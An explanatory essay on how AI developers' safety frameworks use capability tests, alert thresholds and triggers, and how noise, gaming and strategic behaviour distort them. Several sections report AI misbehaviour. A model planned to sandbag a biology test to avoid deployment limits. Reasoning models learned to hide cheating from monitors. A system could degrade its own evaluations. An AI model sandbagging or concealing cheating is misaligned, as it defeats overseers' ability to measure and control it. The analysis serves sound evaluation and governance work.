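# Early-warning indicators and triggers in AI developers' safety frameworks, and how strategic behaviour defeats them

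## What indicators, thresholds and triggers are, and who might distort them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publishes what it will do if its models become dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, each have one. Most frameworks centre on a promise that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will put stronger safeguards in place before releasing it, and will delay or halt its work if it cannot. A company can keep this promise only if it notices the ability in time. It therefore watches indicators, which are measurements that should change as the danger approaches, such as scores on tests of dangerous skills, the computing power that goes into a model, and counts of misuse. It then attaches a required response to a particular reading. Several parties gain from low readings,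 and some of them can influence the measurements.

### Why developers made conditional promises

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) addressed a disagreement between people who thought AI dangerous enough to need a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. A conditional promise lets both sides keep their forecasts. METR argued that, if the tests are accurate, development stops where dangerous abilities appear and otherwise continues. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) described the same compromise, in which people who expect danger soon can expect safeguards soon, while sceptics can expect little more than testing. The name "if-then commitment" comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio,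 Hinton and colleagues, 2023).

There were also practical reasons. Safeguards against theft or misuse take a long time to build, and naming an ability lets a security team know what to prepare for. Voluntary promises could also prepare developers for regulation, which both METR and the Carnegie paper treated as eventually necessary. Anthropic adopted the first framework in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later described the policy as "an internal forcing function", meant to make safeguards a condition of launching a model. The company also hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Rivals did copy it, but the attempt to persuade others to act mostly failed, partly because Anthropic's own readings were too ambiguous to convince outsiders. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety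 Policies* (2025) listed twelve published frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds. By then California had also passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework.

### The parts of a trigger

Take an invented company that fears its next model will let amateurs attack water supplies.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Harm feared | An amateur cuts off a town's water with a cyberattack |
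| Capability threshold | The model can guide a person with no security training through breaking into a water utility's control system |
| Indicator | The number of exercises, out of 40 on a simulated utility network, that the model solves |
| Alert threshold | 20 of 40 |
| Decision-maker | The head of safety, who must rule within ten days and inform the board |
| Response | No release until the company has filters that block such requests and better protection against theft of the model |

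The trigger is the rule that ties the reading to the response: once the model solves 20 exercises, the release waits.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) borrows from aviation and nuclear power and proposes that developers begin by stating how much risk they will tolerate. American aviation rules, for instance, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The water company might accept a 1% chance per year that its model helps someone disable a utility. It would then use that figure and an account of how such an attack unfolds to work out how capable the model may become before its filters must reach a given strength. Any two of tolerated risk, capability level and safeguard strength determine the third. Developers mostly skip the starting figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and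 colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and none reached 25% on defining the risk that the company tolerates. Without that figure, outsiders have little way to check why a capability threshold is set where it is.

The widest gap is between the capability threshold and the indicator. A direct test would have amateurs attack a real utility, which nobody can do. The Carnegie paper makes the same point about biological weapons, where the ideal experiment would end with someone releasing one. Testers therefore use easier stand-ins. A model that fails one probably lacks the real ability, but a model that passes may or may not have it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and heard the same worry about "red lines", their term for limits that should set off a big response.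 One participant said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. People can argue about whether a model has reached a vaguely worded threshold, and replacing the wording with an exact score lets them work on changing the score instead.

The alert threshold is below the capability threshold because the model may improve between tests, and testers' attempts to draw out everything it can do (elicitation) may fall short. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety buffer.

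Even when a threshold is an exact number, someone has to decide whether it has been crossed. Someone will object that the simulated network had a flaw, or that the answers to eight exercises had leaked into the training data. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues for setting thresholds in advance because safeguards take time to prepare and decisions become ad hoc without a prior threshold. A former researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that red lines are "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

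Indicators also differ in timing. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, distinguishes lagging indicators, which count injuries and other events that have already happened, from leading indicators, which can reveal a problem beforehand. It advises employers to use leading indicators to drive change and lagging ones to measure whether the change worked. For the water company, the exercise score is a leading indicator, and the number of real break-ins that attackers carried out with the model's help is a lagging one. A lagging indicator has the advantage of recording real events, but it is a poor basis for a trigger when the first event could be a catastrophe. Minor incidents may still warn of a worse one.

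### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when the reading reaches the alert threshold even though the model is nowhere near having the dangerous ability. A miss occurs when the model has the ability but the reading stays below the threshold.

A false alarm harms the company and its customers by delaying a launch, holding back a useful product, and making engineers work on filters nobody needed yet. These losses are significant. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue. False alarms also make people take the trigger less seriously. METR warned in 2023 against tests that "constantly sound false alarms", and a head of safety who has seen several will find it easier to dismiss the next alarm. A miss does the company no immediate harm. The model ships on time, and the harm comes later,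 perhaps to the town without water. Because of this difference in who is harmed and when, most of the pressure on indicators is to keep them low.

How often should one expect misses from tests that everyone runs in good faith? Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place danger on a single scale. The model's true level is *y*, the threshold is *y\**, and testers report the highest level that any of their tests demonstrates, so they can underestimate the danger but not overestimate it. Let *r(u)* be the rate at which the tests pick up an ability at level *u*. The chance of missing a crossing is then

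P(miss) = exp(−∫ *r(u)* d*u*), with the integral running from *y\** to *y*.

When a model crosses the threshold, the integral is zero and the tests are certain to miss it. Detection becomes likely only as the model moves further past the threshold. If *r* is 1 everywhere, the tests miss a model half a unit past the threshold 61% of the time and a model two units past it 14% of the time.

Under the same formula, if the company adds a safety buffer by setting its alert threshold two units below the capability threshold, the chance that a model reaches the dangerous ability without an alert falls from 100% to 14%. However, the alert also goes off for models that are still harmless. The formula leaves out false alarms in the strict sense, where a model passes a test above its true level, because Bova and colleagues assume this never happens. Real models sometimes pass such tests because they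 have memorised similar tasks.

### Who gains from moving the reading

The company's leaders have the clearest motive to distort the indicators, since a release earns money and a delay may lose customers to a rival. They also have the most power to do so, because they approve the wording of the framework, pay for the tests and appoint the person who rules on the result. They do not always want to understate a model's capabilities. An alert can be good publicity, and some of the sceptics whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that AI companies answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate what their models can do.

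Staff have smaller, more ordinary reasons to distort results. An engineer whose launch depends on the water exercises may stop looking for better ways to prompt the model once the score stands at 18, even if nobody orders it. A worried safety researcher may favour a higher score. Campos and colleagues want an audit function that is isolated from peer pressure and can challenge decisions. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

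The model under test may also distort the results by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) describes the motive as avoiding the restrictions that follow a display of high capability. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) reproduce the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 on a biology test whose documentation stated that a high score would prevent deployment. The model worked out the correct answers and planned to submit some wrong ones to stay under 50%. It then reconsidered, guessed that the test was really about its ethics, and submitted the correct answers. Sandbagging is a concern even if models have no desires because, as Kovařík and colleagues point out, it is enough that a model behaves as if it were reasoning strategically.

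Users want to keep their access. Most have no reason to think about triggers, but someone planning an attack has a strong reason to keep the misuse count low, for instance by spreading requests over many accounts. Similarly, virus writers have long tried to make their programs recognise the decoy machines that antivirus companies set up, and the companies have responded with better decoys.

Rival developers gain when a competitor halts, and they can affect its trigger without interfering with its tests. METR and the Carnegie paper both suggested that a framework might include an escape clause that lets a company continue if less careful rivals are pressing ahead. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. Under either arrangement, a rival that releases a model without safeguards makes other companies' triggers less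 strict, whether or not it meant to. Bova and colleagues add that competition can keep companies from developing good tests or acting on the results.

### Gaming, honest error and selection

Suppose the water company's model scores 12 of 40 but can guide an amateur through the break-in. Somebody may have arranged the low score, much as Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. Or the testers may have made an honest mistake, such as giving the model too little time or the wrong tools.

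A score can also be misleading without anyone distorting it deliberately or making a mistake. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. The experimenters wanted to keep out fast replicators, so they checked replication rates in particular test episodes. The population evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast everywhere else. This happened without any organism planning it, because the ones that happened to slow down during tests survived.

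Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, applies the same reasoning to the training of AI models. A developer finds that a model cheats on its tasks, and in training it withholds the reward whenever a monitor detects cheating. Let the monitor detect open cheating with probability *d*<sub>O</sub> and concealed cheating with the lower probability *d*<sub>K</sub>, let a successful cheat earn 1, and let concealment cost *c*. Concealed cheating then pays better than open cheating whenever

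*d*<sub>O</sub> − *d*<sub>K</sub> > *c*.

With detection rates of 90% and 30% and a concealment cost *c* of 0.1, concealment is easily the better strategy. On tasks that have no honest solution, the penalty eliminates cheating only if *d*<sub>K</sub>, the detection rate for concealed cheating, exceeds 1 − *c* − *k*, where *k* is the cost of cheating at all. If *k* is 0.05, the monitor has to catch more than 85% of concealed cases. Below that rate, the count of detected cheating can fall while the cheating continues, so the developer's indicator improves misleadingly. This result comes from a simple mathematical model, but Hochberg cites an experiment with a similar outcome. Researchers penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating, and after long training it still cheated but no longer revealed its intent.

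These distortions need different remedies. Better testing methods correct honest error, and independent testers with real authority make gaming harder. Selection can distort results even when the developer acts in good faith, so countering it requires a measurement that played no part in training the model or in choosing among its versions.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. It describes a regulator who cares about a goal, sees only a measure of it, and accepts whatever meets a cut-off on that measure. For a safety trigger, the goal is low danger, the measure is a test score, and the company lets through any model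 that scores below the alert threshold.

*Regressional* Goodhart requires only chance error. If a measure equals the goal plus chance error, picking the highest score also favours lucky errors. Meta, for example, privately tried 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, before releasing Llama 4, and the top score among them was partly luck. If luck and true quality vary equally and follow bell curves, luck accounts on average for half of the winner's lead over the average. Similarly, a company that releases whichever version scores lowest on a danger test will tend to underestimate that version's danger. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this form seems the easiest to beat, since a statistician can discount the score for expected luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both are right, because the discount corrects the estimate without removing the noise.

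In the *extremal* form, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but stops tracking it at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Anthropic's quick biology tests have reached such a point. Low scores used to support an argument that risk was low, but the company's models now pass most of the tests, and the passes do not establish that risk is high.

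*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure, or on a link between the measure and the goal, and breaks the connection between them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes an automatic scorer that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Choosing the answers it scores highest then yields longer answers that are no better. The water company would break the connection in the same way if it trained its model to refuse the 40 exercises but left the underlying skill intact.

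The *adversarial* form involves another agent with its own goals, such as a model that gives wrong answers to stay under an alert threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. The name comes from a story from colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. A bonus for launching on time could have a similar effect on a testing team.

Only the adversarial form requires a strategic actor. The others can arise from noise, progress into unfamiliar territory or a well-meant intervention. But an adversary works through the same mechanisms, by exploiting noise, pushing the measure to an extreme or setting it directly, so an innocent explanation for a broken indicator does not rule out manipulation. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* could set the adversarial form aside because its models were too weak to attempt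 it. Claude 3.7's plan for the biology test, though the model dropped it, shows that this reason no longer holds.

More testing may not be enough against such an actor. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes an AI system that games a fixed set of tests from one capable enough to degrade the tests themselves. Wider coverage helps against the first, but the second system's own actions partly determine how much the tests cover. The paper presents this as a conjecture, without proof.

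## Writing the threshold: what the main frameworks say should set off a response

The three main frameworks are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Google published version 3.1 in April 2026, and Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect in July and was still listed as current on 2 December. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach in May, when it added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements. OpenAI also announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. All three companies describe the dangerous abilities in words and none writes a test score into a threshold, so a great deal depends on how someone later interprets the wording.

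### OpenAI's five criteria and two levels

OpenAI begins by deciding which dangers get a threshold at all. It tracks a capability closely only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the model's ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI has or can build tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
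4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm in the same way, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

Three capabilities qualify: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The second criterion can exclude a serious danger because it is hard to test. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list of "Research Categories", which have no capability thresholds, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. Sandbagging is on the same list, and OpenAI plans to respond to it by finding a testing method that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Chemical weapons have a threshold, but OpenAI uses its biology tests as the indicator for both biological and chemical capability, so a model that was unusually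 good at chemistry and mediocre at biology might not set off an alert.

Each tracked capability has two levels. High means that a model significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical means that it creates a new kind of threat. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process through connected equipment with no human involved. In cybersecurity, High means that the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Critical means that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given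 only a general goal.

At High, OpenAI requires protection against theft of the model during development and safeguards against misuse before release. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it decides what would end the halt. The 2025 text contains no such standard, and OpenAI expected to update the text before any model reached Critical. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated a model Critical for cybersecurity for the first time. Two weeks earlier, it had said the update was still to come.

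OpenAI runs automated tests to decide whether a model has reached a level. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that the company sets beforehand. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, considers the scores alongside other evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. If the scores stay below the thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. If the scores exceed them, the group can still ask for a deeper study before it concludes that the model has reached the level.

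### Google's Critical and Tracked Capability Levels

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. A single level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help, in certain "reference scenarios", to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The cybersecurity level has similar wording for high-impact attacks. Google DeepMind also has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet its five criteria.

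Version 3.1 introduced lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers the same four kinds of weapon. The other is Google's main threshold for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A model reaches this threshold when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Inconclusive tests are enough to meet this condition, which puts the burden of proof on Google. For the weapons and cybersecurity thresholds, an assessment has to indicate that the model provides the help.

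A Tracked level is a threshold for a lesser harm and calls for lighter safeguards, while an alert threshold only warns that a Critical level may be near. If Google ran the water company from the previous section, a Tracked level might describe a model that could help someone cut off a village's water for a day, and a Critical level one that could help someone poison a city. The 20 exercises out of 40 would be an alert threshold for the Critical level.

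When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how far it is from the Critical level and prepares a response plan. If the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from that level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible after a false alarm, but it also allows the company to change a threshold that its own model has just reached.

Once a model reaches a Critical level for misuse, Google must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing it externally. It must also write a safety case, which is an argument that the safeguards are adequate, written so that colleagues or outsiders could assess it. A Tracked level requires a risk assessment but no safety case. These requirements don't apply to internal use or further development of a model that is dangerous only through misuse. Google does require adequate security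 against theft for further development, but it has no equivalent of OpenAI's instruction to halt.

### Anthropic's table and its two sets of promises

Anthropic's policy lists four capability or usage thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. The other two thresholds cover automated research and misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. There is no threshold for cybersecurity, although Anthropic notes that the policy does not cover every risk it works on.

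The threshold in the misalignment row depends on usage as well as capability. AI systems cross it when people rely on them heavily, they have extensive access to sensitive assets, and they are capable enough of acting independently and deceptively that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. The same model could therefore be below the threshold as a writing assistant and above it after Anthropic lets it manage the training of its successor. A capability test alone would not detect this change, so somebody also has to track where the company uses the model and what it can access. Anthropic can stay below the threshold by restricting the model's access, which would reduce the actual risk as well as the measured risk.

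The table's remaining columns separate what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the row on new weapons, the company plans to share warning signs with policymakers and to apply at least its existing "ASL-3" protections to a wider range of uses. These protections include filters, access controls and security measures. For the industry, it recommends a much stricter standard, under which a developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model. This would probably require security close to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute.

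Anthropic declines to commit to following the industry-wide column on its own, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. How closely Anthropic's plans match the recommendations now varies by row. It expects to meet the industry standard for basic weapons and for misaligned systems, but does not guarantee it. For new weapons, it does not say that it expects to meet the standard.

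The table below compares the biology, cybersecurity and misalignment thresholds. "Binding" means only that the company has said it will respond in the way listed. Each company can amend its own policy.

| Threshold | Indicator named | Who decides | Response | Binding or aspirational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, biology and cyber | Automated tests with preset scores; deeper studies | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Security controls; safeguards before release | Binding |
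| OpenAI: Critical, biology and cyber | The same | The same | Halt development until a standard exists, then meet it | Binding |
| Google: Critical levels, weapons and cyber | Early-warning tests, alert thresholds, expert opinion | "Appropriate governance function" | Safeguards and a safety case before external release | Process binding; specific security levels recommended |
| Google: Tracked levels, weapons and misalignment | Early-warning tests, expert opinion | The same | Risk assessment and proportionate safeguards | Process binding |
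| Anthropic: two weapons rows | None fixed in advance | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Maintain ASL-3 protections; extend them for new weapons | Company plan firm; industry column aspirational |
| Anthropic: misaligned systems | None fixed in advance | The same | Publish capabilities, monitoring and overall risk | Reporting binding; industry column aspirational |

### Which words can be measured

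OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity refers to "functional zero-day exploits", meaning working attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. Testers can check most of this by running the attack, asking the makers whether they knew of the flaw, and reading the logs to see whether a person helped. The attacks must also work in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which takes judgement to assess. The three most widely used browsers might count as many, even if thirty obscure systems might not. The wording also gives no success rate or budget. A model that breaks into a system once in a thousand expensive attempts has in some sense shown the ability, but it poses a different danger from one that succeeds every time. When OpenAI placed Astra at this level, its expert-led evidence came from a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, so someone had to judge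 that success there was enough.

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers systems that "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. A tester can recruit people with such degrees, give half of them the model and compare the results. If the group without the model completes three of ten laboratory steps and the group with it completes five, a statistical test can show whether the difference is likely to be chance, but not whether two extra steps "significantly help" someone make a real weapon. The threshold also requires that people could deploy the weapon, which no acceptable trial can test. Anthropic is more specific about new weapons, with footnotes explaining that a "small number" of specialists means, for example, hundreds, and that a catastrophe means something comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

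Google's weapons threshold depends on expected harm. Extra expected harm in a year is roughly

number of attempts × increase in the chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose that ten groups attempt an attack each year, that the model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 3%, and that a successful attack kills 5,000 people. The model then adds 10 × 0.02 × 5,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year. If only one group tries, the same model adds 100. A trial with volunteers could at best estimate the two-percentage-point increase. The number of groups and the death toll come from expert opinion. Google gives no number of deaths or dollars for "severe", so people who agreed on an estimate could still disagree about whether the harm was severe.

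This threshold is close to what people in the field call an outcome-based threshold, which starts from the harm and works back to the model. Meta took the approach further in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, where it listed catastrophic outcomes, described scenarios that could lead to each, and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of them. OpenAI credits that framework as a partial source for its five criteria. An outcome-based threshold has the advantage of ignoring abilities that don't lead to harm, such as scoring well on a biology exam when the real obstacle is laboratory skill. But it requires more guesswork than a task-based threshold, because it also depends on attackers, defences and available alternatives. The word "uniquely" adds another weakness, since a model does not uniquely enable an attack if a rival's model enables it too.

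The companies have limited this problem by fixing a baseline in their thresholds. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools of 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, with a world where the best models are those of 2023. A moving baseline would be easy to exploit, and it could hide a large increase even if no one intended it to. If each of ten successive models raised a novice's chance of success by four percentage points over its predecessor, no single release would look significant, but together they would add forty points.

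### Exact and vague wording

Staff can manipulate an exact score, and executives can reinterpret a vague phrase. Suppose the water company's engineers can lower a model's score by four through half-hearted prompting. A model that would solve 23 exercises with full effort then scores 19, just under the alert threshold of 20, and goes on sale. If the company replaced the number with "a substantial share of the exercises", a head of safety under pressure to launch might decide that this means three-quarters, or 30, and a model that solves 29 would go on sale. The exact rule is better in this case because the score is harder to move than the meaning of the phrase.

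The vague rule works better if the score is easy to manipulate. A model that fails on purpose might solve only five exercises, and the company would still have complied with its exact rule. Under the vague rule, a reviewer could cite as evidence the harder networks that the same model repairs for customers every day. Exact thresholds therefore suit indicators that are difficult to influence, while judgement is safer where the score is unreliable and the judge has no stake in the launch. At OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the judges are executives or internal bodies, so vague wording leaves most of the discretion to people whose company gains from a release.

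xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provided an example of an exact threshold in its framework of August 2025. It undertook to release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models assert things they do not believe. Anyone could check the result. But a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, and a developer could train on a public test. The number was precise without being closely tied to a danger.

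Anthropic moved the other way in 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance. It argued that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are good reasons not to put a particular test in a policy that lasts for years, but weaker reasons for having no number at all, since a company could publish the score that would trigger an alert shortly before testing each model. OpenAI's indicative thresholds are a partial version of this, though the committee can weigh them against other evidence.

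Vague wording can also weaken the response. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this describes what any dangerous capability would need and so sets no particular standard. OpenAI's framework also lists examples of safeguards, but OpenAI states that they are not a definitive checklist, so the objection is right about the general requirement. Google's "acceptable level" is vague in the same way. Even an exact capability threshold would achieve little if the company could decide for itself that almost any filter was sufficient.

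Flexible wording can also allow an earlier response. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met by progress that the company will "observe or expect". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of expected future models, although it did not think its newest released model had reached it. If the threshold had covered only observed progress, Anthropic would have had to wait to make that declaration.

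### Precursory capabilities as tripwires

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, has proposed more exact and earlier thresholds. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), Matteo Pistillo of Apollo argues that frameworks should track "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities a model needs before it can have a dangerous one. He wants standards bodies to draw up a common list so that companies do not each invent their own. An earlier Apollo paper, Pistillo and Stix's *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), groups such abilities into zones by how close they are to a red line. Developers would report them to government AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests revealed them.

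In the water company example, the dangerous ability might break down into five steps: identifying the company's control system, finding a flaw in it, writing a working attack, moving from the office network to the pumps, and explaining all this to an amateur. Each step is easier to define and test than the whole ability. The AI developer could test the model more closely once it can do two steps and restrict access once it can do four.

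Testing the steps separately could provide earlier warning. If an attack needs all five steps, and the model succeeds at each independently with probability *p*, the whole attack succeeds with probability *p*⁵. That is 3% at *p* = 0.5, 33% at 0.8 and 77% at 0.95. A model that succeeds at each step half the time would therefore score close to zero on a test of the complete attack, although tests of the separate steps would already show its progress. Its score on the complete attack would then rise steeply as it improved at each step.

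In its row on automated research, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add similar thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. Google's Tracked levels also come earlier, but they are defined by a smaller harm rather than by a component of the larger one.

Tripwires on single steps would often go off for models that pose little danger, because many precursory capabilities are ordinary useful skills. A good programming assistant finds flaws in software, and a good teacher explains technical material to amateurs. Requiring several steps together would reduce these false alarms but give up some of the early warning. More thresholds also require more tests. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments in 2024 because testing every three months had led teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and better methods. Running five sets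 of tests for each danger could likewise leave less time for thorough testing and better methods.

Breaking a danger into steps can also lead developers to miss it. An attacker who already knows how to reach the pumps needs a model for only the other four steps, so the two together become dangerous before the model can do all five. A model might also find a route that isn't on the list, such as tricking an employee into opening the valves. And with a common public list, every developer would know which skills to suppress during testing, and every attacker would know which ones to look for.

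## Capability evaluations as triggers: choosing tests and setting the alert level

Once a company has defined a threshold, it needs tests that can show a model approaching it. Google DeepMind calls its tests "early warning evaluations" and compares the results with an alert threshold. The alert should go off if a model might reach the Critical level before the next full assessment. A developer has to decide which tasks to test, what kind of test to use, how hard to push the model, where to set the alert level and how often to test. A poor choice on any of these can keep the alert from going off when it should, even if nobody intends that.

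### From a threat model to a set of tasks

A threat model is an account of who might cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains how the company built one for cybersecurity. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous fifteen years, and experts estimated what each phase of an attack cost and how much of it AI might come to automate. Google then identified four skills that such attacks need: researching a target, writing attack software, using existing tools and staying hidden. Google and an outside company developed 50 challenges to test these skills, 12 of them hard.

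The cost estimates help in choosing tasks. Suppose the attack on the water utility takes $100,000 of skilled work, including $70,000 to find a flaw in the control system and $5,000 to write deceptive emails. A model that writes all the emails saves the attacker 5%, while one that halves the work of finding the flaw saves 35%. Most of the exercises should therefore be about finding flaws, even though email writing is easier to test.

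A threat model also determines who should take part in a trial with human participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study of an unreleased model at Amazon. In three of the four CBRN domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), the imagined attacker was a lone person with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Participants in the biological part needed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science, but could not hold a degree in the field. Fixing these details beforehand makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result by arguing that the participants were too skilled.

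### Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift trials

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer can score. It is cheap and easy to repeat. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) suggests using benchmarks first to compare a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, more expensive tests may be unnecessary. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, likewise starts with low-cost tests. Google uses its multiple-choice biology questions mainly to rule out danger, because the knowledge they test is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm.

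In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge what they receive. Google's specialists worked through attack scenarios stage by stage, compared Gemini 3 Pro's answers with what a web search would provide, and found that the model mostly saved time. Outside testers who examined chemical and biological risks found that it might save trained users time but gave less trained users little help and sometimes hindered them. A specialist can fill gaps in the model's answers without noticing, so red-teaming alone may give a poor estimate of what a novice could do with the model's help.

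An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people by comparing those who have it with those who do not. Gupta and colleagues divided 527 non-experts into three groups and had them plan an attack. One group had only a search engine, another had the model from the start, and the third made a plan with the search engine and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

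The researchers set the decision rule in advance. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least 10% of the scoring range, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only the radiological domain met this standard. However, the model exceeded a separate 10% threshold for expert-level instruction in all four domains, with between 19% and 69% of the rated material reaching expert level. If Amazon had used that indicator alone, all four domains would have triggered an alert instead of one.

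Amazon then trained the model against the weaknesses it had found and updated its filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. That result is evidence that the safeguards work on the tested scenarios, but it doesn't show that the underlying ability is gone. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts had to guess whether they would work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical work instead. They gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The novices received safety training but no instruction in the laboratory work. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that together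 resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus.

In the language-model group, 5.2% completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language-model group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that using the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

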